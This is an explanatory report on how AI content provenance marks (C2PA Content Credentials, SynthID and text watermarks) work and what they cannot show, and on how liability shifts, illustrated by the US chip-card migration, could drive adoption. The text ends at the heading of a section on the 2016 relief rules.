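# Liability shifts and the adoption of AI content provenance standards

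## What provenance marks are and who pays for them

Content provenance is the history of a media file: which device or program made it, when, and what anyone changed afterwards. A provenance mark is any machine-readable sign of that history. Two kinds are widely used, signed metadata and watermarks. Signed metadata is cryptographically signed information about a file's origin that travels with the file. A watermark is a signal that is hidden in the content itself, such as in a picture's pixels, and can be found by a matching detector. Demand for both has grown because generative AI has made realistic pictures, voices and video cheap to produce.

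A liability shift is a rule that moves a loss onto whichever party to a transaction has not adopted a given standard. The best-known case is chip payment cards, where the side that had not adopted the chip became responsible for fraud that a chip would have stopped. Provenance marks raise a similar economic problem. The company that marks a file spends money and takes commercial risks, but most of the benefit goes to people who may never deal with that company, such as viewers a fake would have deceived or a person whose face appears in the fake.

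### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose someone makes a picture with ChatGPT and posts it on a social network. OpenAI is the developer, meaning the company that makes or offers the generative AI system. It puts signed metadata and a watermark in the images that ChatGPT produces.

The metadata follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), known publicly as Content Credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the coalition draws on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, a venture of the BBC and Microsoft. Google, Meta and Amazon also take part. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) cautions against reading too much into the standard, because it is an industry specification and not a government or international one. C2PA charges no royalties for the specification,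 so the costs of adopting it lie elsewhere.

Signing takes a few steps. OpenAI's software first writes a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions: what tool made it, when, and whether AI took part. It then computes a hash, a short number derived from the file that will almost certainly come out different if anyone changes even one pixel. The assertions and the hash go into a package called a manifest, and the software signs the manifest with a secret key. With the matching public key, anyone can check later that neither the picture nor the statements have changed. If the user edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, that program adds a new manifest containing a hash of the old one, so the records form a chain. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, gives a plain account of this process, and also of its weak spot in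 governance: firms such as Adobe that build the signing tools help to decide which signers count as trustworthy. (Katz leads policy at Encypher, a company that builds provenance infrastructure.)

The watermark in the picture is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. An encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. The signal holds much less information than a manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the two marks as complementary because metadata provides the detail and the watermark can remain when the metadata is gone. A check can also find intact metadata but no watermark. In an example from OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for programmers, the metadata gives the signer, the model and the creation time to the second, but the search finds no watermark.

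Next the picture reaches a platform, a service that distributes other people's content. The platform has to preserve the metadata when it resizes and compresses the upload, read any marks, and show users the result in a form they understand. Katz says the most common failure is losing the manifest at this stage, since uploading a file or converting its format often discards it automatically. Taking a screenshot also loses the manifest, because it creates a new file with no history. The watermark often survives a screenshot, though heavy cropping or compression can destroy it.

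C2PA's remedy for lost metadata is to keep a second copy of the manifest in an online store and hide an identifier in the picture as a watermark. A checker can then use the identifier to fetch the manifest. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of techniques against many possible attacks and judged this pairing the most promising way to get results that a platform could show the public with confidence. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so the endorsement is not neutral, but the study also openly describes the limits of both techniques.

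A viewer may see a small "cr" badge or a label, and can also upload the file to a checking tool. OpenAI's tool checks only for OpenAI's own marks. A viewer with a picture of unknown origin would have to try one tool after another.

Cameras can also sign photographs. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do so, and Sony, Canon, Nikon and Google's Pixel phones have followed. Apple had made no commitment by August 2026, according to Katz. Signing inside a camera is harder than signing on a developer's servers because the camera's owner controls the device that holds the secret key. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence results at all, and that manufacturers need a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that holds the key.

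### What marks cannot show

A missing mark does not prove that a human made the file. The developer may not mark its output. Midjourney, a popular image generator, embedded no manifest as of August 2026. The file may come from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so the user can leave marking out. It may also predate marking or have lost its marks as it circulated. People can also remove marks on purpose, and Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat every current technique. OpenAI's checking tool therefore gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

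The presence of a mark also proves less than many viewers would assume. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the scene in it took place. An OpenAI mark shows that one of the company's tools probably processed the file, but does not distinguish a wholly synthetic picture from a photograph with a retouched corner. When Meta began labelling AI content, photographers found the label on real pictures they had only edited, and the company changed its policy. Attackers can also forge marks to make a genuine picture appear synthetic, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack.

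Watermark detection has a further limit, since it is statistical. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, work through an example with text. Suppose a platform scans a million documents, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, carry a watermark. The detector catches 90% of those, which is 900. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, which is 999. The share of flagged documents that really carry the mark is therefore

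900 / (900 + 999) ≈ 47.4%

so more than half the alarms are false, from a detector that errs on only one unmarked document in a thousand. The result depends heavily on how rare the mark is, and if half the documents carried it, false alarms would be a tiny fraction of the total. For anyone who wants to attach consequences to a single file, though, the rare case is often the relevant one.

Text is the hardest medium to watermark. OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, uses a secret key to steer the random choice among plausible next words, and a detector with the same key tests whether a passage follows the resulting pattern more often than expected by chance. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, OpenAI measured detection rates across the 24 official EU languages ranging from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. The company can strengthen the signal where detection rates are low. Short passages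 and computer code leave little room for a signal because they offer few choices of wording.

### Costs and benefits by party

The direct cost of embedding a mark is small for a large developer. OpenAI reports that its text watermark has a negligible effect on speed, and that benchmark scores with and without it differ by no more than they normally vary between runs. Phan and colleagues note that some other methods take extra computation because the developer must generate several candidate passages and discard most of them. Developers must also keep secret keys safe for years, because a detector needs the old key to recognise old content.

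Embedding marks is cheap, but reading them costs more. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, but *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) finds that the developers that watermark text each use their own scheme and keys, and share no detection interface. A platform that wanted to recognise all the watermarks would have to arrange access with each developer separately. OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio up to a quota. It offers higher quotas for newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers but excludes commercial fraud prevention, even though detecting fakes is clearly useful for that work. Developers have a reason to limit access, since an attacker can learn from a detector by querying it many times.

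| Party | Part in the chain | Main costs | Main gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Embeds marks and offers a detector | Engineering and key management; users who leave for unmarked rivals; blame for false matches | Little direct revenue; a way to keep its own output out of training data; some reputation for responsibility |
| Platform | Preserves, reads and displays marks | Changes to upload systems; many separate detectors; complaints about wrong labels | Better information for moderation; possibly more trust from users |
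| Camera maker | Signs at the moment of capture | Secure hardware, certificates and testing | A selling point for customers who must prove that pictures are genuine, such as news photographers |
| Viewer | Notices a label or runs a check | Time and attention; the risk of over-reading a label | Protection against deception and fraud, where marks survive |
| Impersonated person | None | No expense for marking, but the harm when it fails | Faster recognition of a fake; evidence in a dispute |

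The last two rows contain the heaviest losses. Katz cites sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift that drew more than 45 million views on X in under 24 hours in 2024, and an elderly woman in Ontario who lost her life savings in 2025 to a scam that began with a deepfake of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister. Neither victim had any means of marking the content. Katz claims only that provenance metadata might have reduced the harm, and this caution is right, because how much a mark helps a victim depends on whether the harm comes from people believing the fake. A label on the Swift pictures would have told viewers that they were fake without undoing the humiliation, whereas a warning on the Carney advertisement could have changed what the viewer did next.

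### Why a lone adopter risks losing users

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a company that watermarks its text output loses customers, because users who do not want their text identified as AI-written can move to a company that does not watermark, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. The public gains little, because the users with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, which is known as displacement. If every company watermarked its output, none would lose users to a competitor for this reason, but no single company can make that happen, and users could still switch to open-weight models. Liu and colleagues' 2026 version adds two barriers, the question of who should control the detectors and the unfairness of a watermark that treats a person's carefully edited draft as the machine's work.

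OpenAI's history partly fits the argument. The company developed a text watermark but decided not to use it. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists its stated reasons: false positives even at a low rate, stigma for non-native speakers who use the tool legitimately, and the ease of removing the mark. The paper also records speculation that customers' dislike of the idea played a role, since 30% of users in a survey said they would give up ChatGPT if its output carried watermarks. That figure probably overstates how many would leave, because people often threaten to leave a service and then stay. In OpenAI's later tests, by contrast, watermarking did not change users' ratings or other product measures. Those tests show that people do not notice the watermark in the prose, but they are weaker evidence about what a student or an employee would do on learning that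 someone else could check for it.

In October 2026, OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's text in the EU, where the law requires it, but left the feature optional for business customers who use its models through its API. This supports the view of Fábrega and colleagues, who expect that policy will have to drive adoption because disclosure seldom serves a developer's business. Images are a partial exception, since OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to them in 2024, before marking duties applied in the EU or California. The difference is probably because many people pass off AI text as their own work, while fewer have as much to lose from a mark on an image.

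Some uses of watermarks do benefit the developer. Liu and colleagues note that a company can use them to filter its own output from the web pages on which it trains later models, since training on too much synthetic text degrades a model. Users need not know that the mark exists, and nobody outside the company needs the detector. Keeping the mark private removes the competitive risk, but viewers and impersonated people cannot benefit from a mark they cannot read. More generally, Phan and colleagues note that when content passes from one organisation to another, the party that bears the cost of embedding a mark may not be the one that gains from checking it.

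### Identifying files or measuring the whole

Part of the resistance to provenance marks comes from how people expect others to use them. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, distinguish two purposes. In the forensic view, a watermark is for determining whether a particular file came from an AI system. In the ecosystem view, it is for estimating how much synthetic content a music service, a university or a social network contains. They compare the ecosystem use to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. A weak signal is enough for an estimate over millions of files, and someone who strips the mark from a few barely changes the estimate.

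Susser and colleagues then ask who would object under each purpose. When a company buys AI tools for its staff, management wants to know how much they are used, while employees fear surveillance, though a company-wide total gives them less reason to. When a social network offers its own generator, some creators want to pass off synthetic work as their own, so they have a motive to defeat any system that would expose them individually, but hardly any to defeat one that only counts synthetic work. The conflict persists when people generate content with one company's model and publish it somewhere else. The developer then has little reason to produce either totals or labels for individual files, although Susser and colleagues think it would put less political effort into fighting a duty to disclose totals than a duty to label each file.

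This reasoning rests on stylised cases, and nobody has measured how much resistance falls. Estimating a total also requires the platform to supply a representative sample of its content. The larger limitation is that aggregate estimates, though they meet less resistance, are less useful to the people with most at stake. A statistic about synthetic content on a social network doesn't help the person shown in a particular fake, and a rule that assigns a particular loss needs evidence about a particular file.

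### Five levers for adoption

Governments and private firms have several ways to make a party adopt a standard that mainly benefits others. These methods differ in who applies the pressure and what the party could lose by not adopting the standard.

- A liability shift acts through losses. A party that has not adopted the standard pays nothing until a loss of the relevant kind occurs, and then bears that loss in place of whoever would otherwise have borne it.
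- A mandate is a legal duty to adopt, backed by penalties that do not depend on any particular loss. The EU and California duties to mark AI output are mandates.
- A gatekeeper condition is a requirement set by a private firm that controls access to users, such as a browser maker or an email provider. A party that ignores it may find its website behind a warning or its messages in the spam folder.
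- A subsidy covers part of the cost of adoption, in money or in kind, for instance through free software.
- A safe harbour is immunity from liability that holds only while a party meets stated conditions. It attracts a party only if that party would otherwise face a liability worth escaping.

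## How moving liability changes the decision to adopt

A rule that shifts a loss to another party reduces the loss only if that party can prevent it for less than it would cost. Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, an idea from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi looked for rules that minimize the combined cost of accidents and the precautions people take against them. If the least-cost avoider bears the loss, no official has to prescribe a precaution, because the avoider compares the cost of the precaution with the loss and picks the lower.

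In the 1990s, US banks had to pay when customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, whereas British regulators favoured the banks, which could often make the customer pay. According to Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan (2015), in the conference talk *The Economics of Retail Payment Security*, Britain had more cash-machine fraud because its banks had less reason to invest in prevention. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two countries differ in many ways, but customers could do very little to make a cash machine secure. Edelman (2010), in *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse*, considers who is best placed to stop online fraud, much of which system operators could prevent or mitigate.

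In card payments it is harder to name one least-cost avoider. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*, a law review article, considers it highly unlikely that any single person or institution qualifies, because prevention depends on many firms along the chain. Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, put this into a model. Fraud losses L depend on care at the point of sale, P, and care within the card network, N, which cost φ and θ per unit. The best combination minimises

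L(P, N) + φP + θN

and at that point the last dollar spent at the till prevents as much fraud as the last dollar spent in the network. The balance can change with technology. Where telephone lines were slow and expensive, as in much of Europe, it made sense to put more security into the card and the terminal. US issuers could check each payment centrally in real time, which Cooper and Zywicki think explains why the country moved to chips so late.

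### Standards that need both sides

When a precaution works only if two parties adopt it, each may wait for the other. Chips, for example, make card payments more secure only when the card has a chip and the terminal can read it.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, call this the bootstrapping problem. In their model, a user pays a cost c to adopt a technology and receives a benefit b(A), which depends on the set A of users who have adopted it. Adoption makes society better off if the adopters' total benefit exceeds their total cost. But each user waits until b(A) > c for them, so the technology spreads only if users can join in an order where each one gains at the moment of joining. Often nobody gains by going first, so nobody adopts, even if a large group would gain by adopting together.

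To illustrate, Ozment and Schechter use a benefit that rises with the share x of users who have adopted, but ever more slowly:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^V − 1

V is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. If V is 2 and adoption costs 1, the benefit exceeds the cost once the share of users who have adopted, x, passes about 0.27. Below that share nobody wants to adopt, and above it everybody does.

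Authentication, which means proving who sent a message, is also less useful when only some senders adopt it. If every honest sender signed their messages, recipients could discard any that were unsigned. Until then, they cannot tell whether an unsigned message is genuine or forged. Recipients who accept unsigned messages give up the main benefit of signatures, while those who reject them lose contact with everyone who has not adopted signing. Ozment and Schechter count this lost contact as a further disadvantage of adoption, so the tipping point comes later. Provenance marks have the same problem, since a platform cannot treat every unmarked picture as fake while so many genuine photographs carry no mark. A secure public record of who signs would help, because recipients could then reject unsigned messages that claim to come from those senders and accept the rest.

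Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get past the tipping point:

- a mandate for everyone
- a mandate for just enough users to tip the balance
- bundling the technology with something early adopters want
- features that pay off inside a single organisation
- an agreement to adopt together
- a subsidy

SSH, a protocol for controlling computers remotely, spread inside organisations. A company that switched its own machines got the full benefit almost at once, without waiting for others to switch. Changing liability can also remove the penalty for adopting first.

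### The chip-card game

Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan's *The Economics of Retail Payments Security*, the written version of the 2015 talk, models the US move to chip cards as a game in which an issuer and a merchant each decide whether to adopt EMV. Adoption costs the issuer 2 for new cards and the merchant 2 for new terminals. If both adopt, card-present fraud falls by 4, and if only one does, fraud stays the same. The numbers are hypothetical, and the model assumes all issuers are alike and all merchants are alike.

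Before the shift, issuers generally bear the losses from card-present fraud. The table shows each side's gain or loss compared with keeping the magnetic stripe, merchant first.

| Before the shift | Issuer does not adopt | Issuer adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant does not adopt | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Merchant adopts | −2, 0 | −2, +2 |

A merchant that adopts spends 2 and gains nothing, whatever the issuer does, because the saving goes to the issuer, so the merchant does not adopt. The issuer can foresee this and does not adopt either, because it would spend 2 on chip cards that no terminal reads. "Neither adopts" is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. An AI developer that pays to mark files is in a similar position to the merchant, because the marks protect strangers.

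From October 2015 the card networks moved the loss to the merchant if the issuer had adopted EMV and the merchant had not. If both had adopted, or neither had, the loss stayed where it was. Only the top right cell changes:

| After the shift (corrected) | Issuer does not adopt | Issuer adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant does not adopt | 0, 0 | −4, +2 |
| Merchant adopts | −2, 0 | −2, +2 |

Once liability shifts, an issuer that adopts gains 2 whether or not the merchant adopts, because either the fraud stops or the merchant pays for it. The issuer can therefore adopt first without risk. The merchant then buys a terminal for 2 to avoid fraud losses of 4, so joint adoption is the only equilibrium.

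For an issuer that adopts alone, this table gives 2, but the published one gives −2, the same as before the shift. The published figure must be a mistake, because the issuer has spent 2 on cards but no longer bears the loss of 4, so it is 2 better off. In the slides of the talk by Hayashi and colleagues, the −2 is struck out and replaced with 2. With the printed figure, "neither adopts" would remain an equilibrium alongside joint adoption, and the paper's statement that joint adoption is the only equilibrium would be false. The bootstrapping problem would also remain, because an issuer that put the chance of merchants following at p would expect 2p − 2(1 − p) from going first, which is positive only if p is above one half.

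### The adoption threshold

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let F be the fraud that joint adoption prevents, and let cₘ and cᵢ be the merchant's and the issuer's costs. If the rule moves the whole of F, the issuer adopts when cᵢ < F, and the merchant then adopts when cₘ < F. If the rule moves only a part S of the loss, the merchant's condition becomes

cₘ < S

S is an expected amount, so it depends on how reliably the rule works in practice. Suppose issuers managed to pass on the loss of 4 only 40% of the time. A merchant that stayed out would then expect to pay 1.6, which is less than the price of a terminal. An issuer that adopted alone would spend 2 and expect to recover only 1.6. Neither side would adopt, so the start-up problem would return.

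The game also leaves out differences between merchants. Suppose chips would prevent only 1 of fraud at a shop where a terminal still costs 2. After the liability shift, the shop loses 1 by staying out and 2 by adopting, so it stays out. This isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since adopting would mean spending 2 to prevent a loss of 1. Cooper and Zywicki give the example of a corner sandwich shop, whose goods are of little use to a criminal with a counterfeit card. By one estimate they cite, a chip terminal cost $500 to $1,000, and many small US merchants had no plans to buy one.

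Cooper and Zywicki argue that the main advantage of a liability shift over a mandate is that merchants can use what they know about their own risk, which neither a regulator nor a card network can easily observe. A uniform mandate set for the average merchant demands too much care from low-risk merchants and too little from high-risk ones. Their argument assumes that the merchant bears all the harm its choice causes. If part of the harm falls on cardholders, who have to replace cards and check statements, some merchants will fail to adopt when they should.

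A shop's risk of fraud may also rise as other shops adopt. Cooper and Zywicki note that chip cards in Europe pushed counterfeiting towards the United States, and fraud could move between shops in the same way. If fraud at the small shop grew from 1 to 3 because criminals had fewer places left to go, it would exceed the unchanged threshold of 2, and a terminal would be worth buying.

Cooper and Zywicki describe the rule as strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence. The issuer pays for counterfeit fraud regardless of fault, unless the merchant has neglected a specified precaution. Tort theory predicts that such a rule makes both parties careful. The merchant takes the precaution to avoid the loss, and the issuer, expecting this, knows it will bear the losses from any remaining fraud. An issuer that expected many merchants not to adopt might instead relax its fraud screening,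 since those merchants would bear the losses. Cooper and Zywicki think this risk is small because a card works at many shops, and those that haven't adopted probably account for a minor share of spending. Careless issuers would also drive up fraud at those shops until more of them adopted, which would return the liability to the issuers. The first argument is stronger, but it only holds once most merchants have terminals.

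### Adoption without a net benefit

The tort prediction also depends on the precaution being worth its cost. In the chip-card game, joint adoption prevents 4 in fraud losses and costs 4, so the total gain is zero. The rule still produces universal adoption, which leaves the issuer 2 better off and the merchant 2 worse off than with the stripe.

Now raise the merchant's cost to 3. It still adopts, because 3 is less than the 4 it would otherwise lose, and the issuer still gains 2. Together they are 1 worse off than if both had kept the stripe. Adoption is worthwhile for the two sides together only if

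cₘ + cᵢ < F

but the liability shift brings it about whenever each cost *separately* is below F. The same saving motivates both sides. The issuer spends money to pass on a loss of 4, and the merchant then spends money to prevent that same loss. With costs of 3.9 each, they would spend 7.8 to prevent 4 of fraud.

A voluntary payment would not have this flaw. Before the shift, joint adoption was worth 2 to the issuer after its own costs, so the issuer would have paid merchants no more than 2 to install terminals. A merchant facing a cost of 3 would have rightly refused. But such bargains are hard to strike. Ozment and Schechter point out that the gains from a network technology are often spread thinly over many users, who would all have to contribute. Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, thinks true bargaining over fraud losses is impossible in card payments because there are too many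 participants.

The figures in the game are invented, so they don't show that the real US migration was wasteful. Hayashi and colleagues warn against using them to judge even whether it was fair. The payoffs measure changes from an unknown starting point and leave out indirect benefits. If chip cards led more customers to pay with a PIN, for example, merchants would pay lower fees to issuers. Merchants might also bear a smaller share of the cost of some other security improvement, such as better checks on online payments. The game also leaves out competition between merchants, which matters a good deal online. It omits some costs too, such as the time customers spend waiting in the queue, which neither side has to count. Cooper and Zywicki cite a *Wall Street Journal* article from August 2016 in which a chip payment took 13 seconds on average, against 6 for a swipe or a mobile payment. High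 adoption is therefore evidence that the rule changed behaviour, but judging whether the change was worthwhile requires a separate comparison of costs and savings.

### Fees and the power to set the rule

The chip-card game also holds prices fixed and gives the merchant only two options. A real merchant can stop accepting cards, and the firm that runs the payment system can change its fees. Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, include both possibilities in a theoretical model. A monopoly payment platform sets a fee f for cardholders and a fee m for merchants, along with the share s of each fraud loss that merchants bear. Fraud occurs with probability x and costs L unless the merchant detects it. The chance of detection, q(d), rises with the merchant's effort d, which costs C(d) per transaction. If cardholders bear no fraud losses, the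 merchant chooses its effort so that

s · x · L · q′(d) = C′(d)

The left side is what the merchant saves by making slightly more effort, and the right side is what that extra effort costs. A larger share s therefore leads merchants to invest more in detection but also leads some to refuse cards, so the platform has to weigh less fraud against fewer transactions.

The platform also adjusts its fees. In an example where the benefits of using cards range evenly from 0 to 1 on both sides, Creti and Verdier find that

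f − m = s · x · L · (1 − q) + C(d)

The cardholder's fee exceeds the merchant's by the merchant's expected fraud loss plus its spending on detection. The platform in effect gives merchants a discount that makes the two sides' total costs equal. Cardholders therefore help pay for fraud through their fees, even though they bear none of it under the rules. Formal liability is a poor guide to who ends up paying, at least where one firm sets the prices for both sides.

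In the model, when only merchants can invest in detection, the platform makes them bear the whole loss, and a planner maximising social welfare would do the same. This is the least-cost-avoider principle. When the platform can also invest, it may put more liability on merchants than is socially best, to capture what they gain from its security spending. Greater liability may also lead strongly risk-averse merchants to spend less on detection, if that spending does little to change the odds of a loss.

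Fee regulation can also affect who is liable for fraud. Regulators in several countries cap the interchange fee, which a merchant's bank pays the issuer on each card payment. Creti and Verdier show in a simple example that a platform responds to a low cap by making merchants liable for more of the fraud, which may harm welfare. Their results concern a stylised monopoly and use no data on actual fees, but they suggest that a regulator should look at the liability rules before deciding what a cap has achieved.

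Cooper and Zywicki are more willing than Levitin to leave liability rules to the card networks. They assume, as a first approximation, that a network acts as a benevolent planner would, because it profits from making the whole system valuable to its users. Levitin rejects this assumption, arguing that the most powerful party sets the rules and often puts losses on whichever party is least able to leave the system when its costs rise, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud. Levitin therefore wants regulators to coordinate security measures through a body that represents everyone in the system, and to act against network rules that restrict how merchants price card payments.

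Levitin points out that nearly identical payment systems have different liability rules and security standards in different countries, so at least some of those rules and standards are probably inefficient. Differences in telephone costs, which Cooper and Zywicki discuss, could explain part of that variation because they change which precautions are cheapest. But they could not justify a rule that leaves a loss with someone who cannot prevent it.

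## The US chip-card liability shift: terms, delays and speed of adoption

The card networks introduced the liability shift themselves, with several years' notice. No US law required chip cards. Visa was the first to announce a shift, in August 2011, with effect from 1 October 2015 (Visa, 2011). Mastercard followed in January 2012, and American Express and Discover later that year. By Visa's account, the US was then the only country that had not committed to a liability shift for chip payments.

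Besides shifting liability, the plan required processors, the firms that carry payment messages between shops and card networks, to be able to handle chip data by April 2013. The trade newspaper American Banker reported that this requirement was the only compulsory part of the plan. Visa also let merchants skip the yearly proof that they met the industry's data security standard if at least 75% of their Visa transactions came from terminals that accepted both chip cards and contactless payments. These merchants still had to follow the standard.

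### Who pays for a counterfeit card

The shift applies to counterfeit cards used in person.

| | Card has no chip | Card has a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant has no chip terminal | Issuer pays | Merchant pays |
| Merchant has a chip terminal | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

Only the top right cell was new in 2015. Strictly, Visa's rule moves the loss to the merchant's bank, which can then pass it on to the merchant. Merchants already bore most fraud losses in card-not-present payments, and the shift did not change that.

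The networks set different rules for losses on lost and stolen cards. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, explain that Mastercard, American Express and Discover moved these losses to whichever side had the riskier set-up, and treated a chip with a PIN as safer than a chip without one. Visa and the domestic PIN debit networks made no such change. A shop whose chip terminal had no PIN pad could therefore lose money on a stolen Mastercard that required a PIN, but not on a stolen Visa card.

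### Enforcement through chargebacks

Suppose a criminal copies the magnetic stripe of a chip card and uses the copy to buy a television at a shop with an old terminal. The cardholder reports the payment to the issuer. If the network's rules make the merchant liable, the issuer starts a chargeback, without having to go to court or prove that anyone was careless. The merchant's processor takes the money out of the merchant's account and returns it to the issuer. The merchant can dispute this afterwards and may get the money back, so merchants' final losses are smaller than the total of their chargebacks.

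In a dispute, the issuer can use the payment record as evidence of whether the terminal read the card's chip or its stripe. A Visa bulletin (2011) required processors to carry Field 55, a data field that includes a cryptographic code that makes each chip payment unique. The issuer knows which of its cards have chips, so if a disputed payment on one of them arrived without chip data, the terminal must have read the stripe.

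A chip terminal may fall back to the stripe when it cannot read the chip, and criminals damage chips on purpose to make this happen. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, issuers generally bear the counterfeit losses from fallback payments. The record therefore also has to show whether the shop lacked a chip terminal or had one that fell back to the stripe.

### What moved issuers

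As in the chip-card game, the shift meant issuers no longer had to wait for merchants. Issuers already paid for most counterfeit fraud, but few US merchants could read chip cards before 2015.

An issuer that still issued cards without chips continued to pay for counterfeit fraud. eWeek's *EMV Liability Shift Still Leaves Missing Pieces* accurately described the rule as making the least compliant participant responsible, but only merchants faced a new penalty, while issuers were rewarded for adopting chips.

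Issuers had other motives too. By the early 2010s many merchants abroad no longer supported magnetic-stripe readers, which made US cards awkward for travellers. Gunn (2011), writing just after Visa's announcement, noted that two of the largest US banks had announced chip-card pilots that spring. Some chip cards would therefore have appeared without the shift, at least for customers who travelled. It is harder to see why issuers would otherwise have put chips on hundreds of millions of cards that rarely left the country.

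### Costs on each side

Cooper and Zywicki cite an estimate of about $2 to make a chip card, against pennies for a stripe card. The usual figure for a terminal is $500 to $1,000, although other estimates run from $100 to $1,500. A rough calculation shows how differently these prices weighed on the two sides. In 2015, counterfeit losses on debit cards verified by signature were about 5.4 basis points, or $5.40 for every $10,000 spent. If a chip spares the issuer that whole loss, the card pays for itself after

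$2 / 0.00054 ≈ $3,700

of purchases, which many cardholders would spend within a year. A merchant buying a terminal for $500 would need about $926,000 of card sales through it to avoid the same amount in fraud, and at $1,000 it would need $1.85 million.

These are averages, and fraud varies widely between shops, but the calculation helps explain why issuers moved faster. It may also explain why prepaid cards lagged behind other cards, since many customers never put $3,700 on one.

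Issuers, merchants and cash-machine operators spent an estimated $10.5 billion preparing for the shift, most of it on merchants' equipment, according to *EMV at 10*, a review of the first decade by the trade magazine Digital Transactions. That estimate is consistent with unit prices, at which replacing the roughly 12 million US terminals would cost $6 billion to $12 billion and a billion chip cards would cost about $2 billion.

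Merchants objected to paying most of this bill. Fortune (2015) made their case by comparing US card fraud of $6.4 billion in 2012 with the $45 billion to $90 billion that merchants paid in interchange fees that year. It questioned why merchants should also pay to prevent fraud when those fees were already supposed to cover it. This objection is about fairness and does not affect whether the shift gave merchants a reason to buy terminals.

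Many small merchants thought the liability shift gave them no reason to upgrade to chip-card terminals. In a July 2015 Wells Fargo survey, which Cooper and Zywicki cite, only 29% planned to upgrade and 21% said they never would. Among those who did not intend to upgrade by the deadline, 46% did not want to pay for a terminal and 41% were not concerned about the shift.

### The pace of adoption

When the deadline arrived, merchants had replaced fewer than a quarter of their terminals, and fewer than half of consumers had a chip card. The card and payment figures below come from EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks own, as reported by Digital Transactions and in Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*. The merchant counts come from Visa. In a chip-to-chip payment, a chip terminal reads a chip card.

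| Year | US chip cards | Merchant locations accepting Visa chip cards | Chip-to-chip share of card-present payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 394 million | 392,000 (at the shift) | 1.98% |
| 2016 | 675 million | 1.81 million | 18.61% |
| 2017 | – | – | 41.2% |
| 2018 | 842 million | – | 53.5% |
| 2019 | 1.07 billion | over 3.5 million (spring) | 63% |
| 2024 | – | – | 93.51% |

The Kansas City Fed found a similar trend in central bank data. The chip-to-chip share rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, but reached only 60% for prepaid cards.

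Four years' notice produced very few chip payments. Nearly all the growth came after merchants began to bear losses, and chips still took about three years to reach half of card-present payments.

The gap between card issuers and merchants was widest in 2016. *Chip-Card Changeover Slowed by Retail, Certification Delays* (Lemos, 2016) reports a survey by the Strawhecker Group, a consulting firm, in which 80% of credit cards had chips but only 44% of merchants had chip terminals. Only 29% of merchants were using the terminals to read chips, so about a third of those with terminals were getting no protection from them.

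Issuers seem to have replaced their busiest cards first. At the end of 2016, only 52.2% of major-brand cards had a chip, but Digital Transactions reported that chip cards carried 96% of spending on Visa credit cards that December. Merchants took longer. At that point, 39% of merchant locations accepted chip cards. In spring 2019, roughly 75% of storefronts did, according to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS.

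### Certification and debit routing

A merchant that bought a chip terminal remained liable until the terminal was certified. Each combination of terminal, till software and processor needed testing, and the three often came from different companies. Certification normally took three to four weeks, but before the deadline it took four to six months for integrated till systems. Lemos reports that most retailers also postponed the change until after the Christmas season and then applied for certification all at once.

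Merchants waiting in the queue for testing had already paid for their terminals but still bore the fraud losses. Hayashi and colleagues say that small and medium-sized merchants suffered most, possibly because processors put large ones first. *EMV at 10* reports that mid-sized merchants had the most trouble. The two accounts are compatible if the smallest shops used simple stand-alone terminals that needed little testing. In either case, a larger penalty would not have increased adoption among merchants already waiting for a test.

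Debit cards had a separate regulatory problem. Regulation II, a Federal Reserve rule, requires every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks so that merchants can choose between them. But Visa and Mastercard held the intellectual property in the chips. They could have met the rule by opening their chips only to each other or to a few chosen partners, which would have put the smaller domestic debit networks at a disadvantage. The dispute lasted until February 2014, when Visa and Mastercard began signing agreements that gave the domestic networks a free licence to the necessary software identifier. By then, 30 of the 50 months between Visa's announcement and the deadline had passed.

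### The 2016 relief rules

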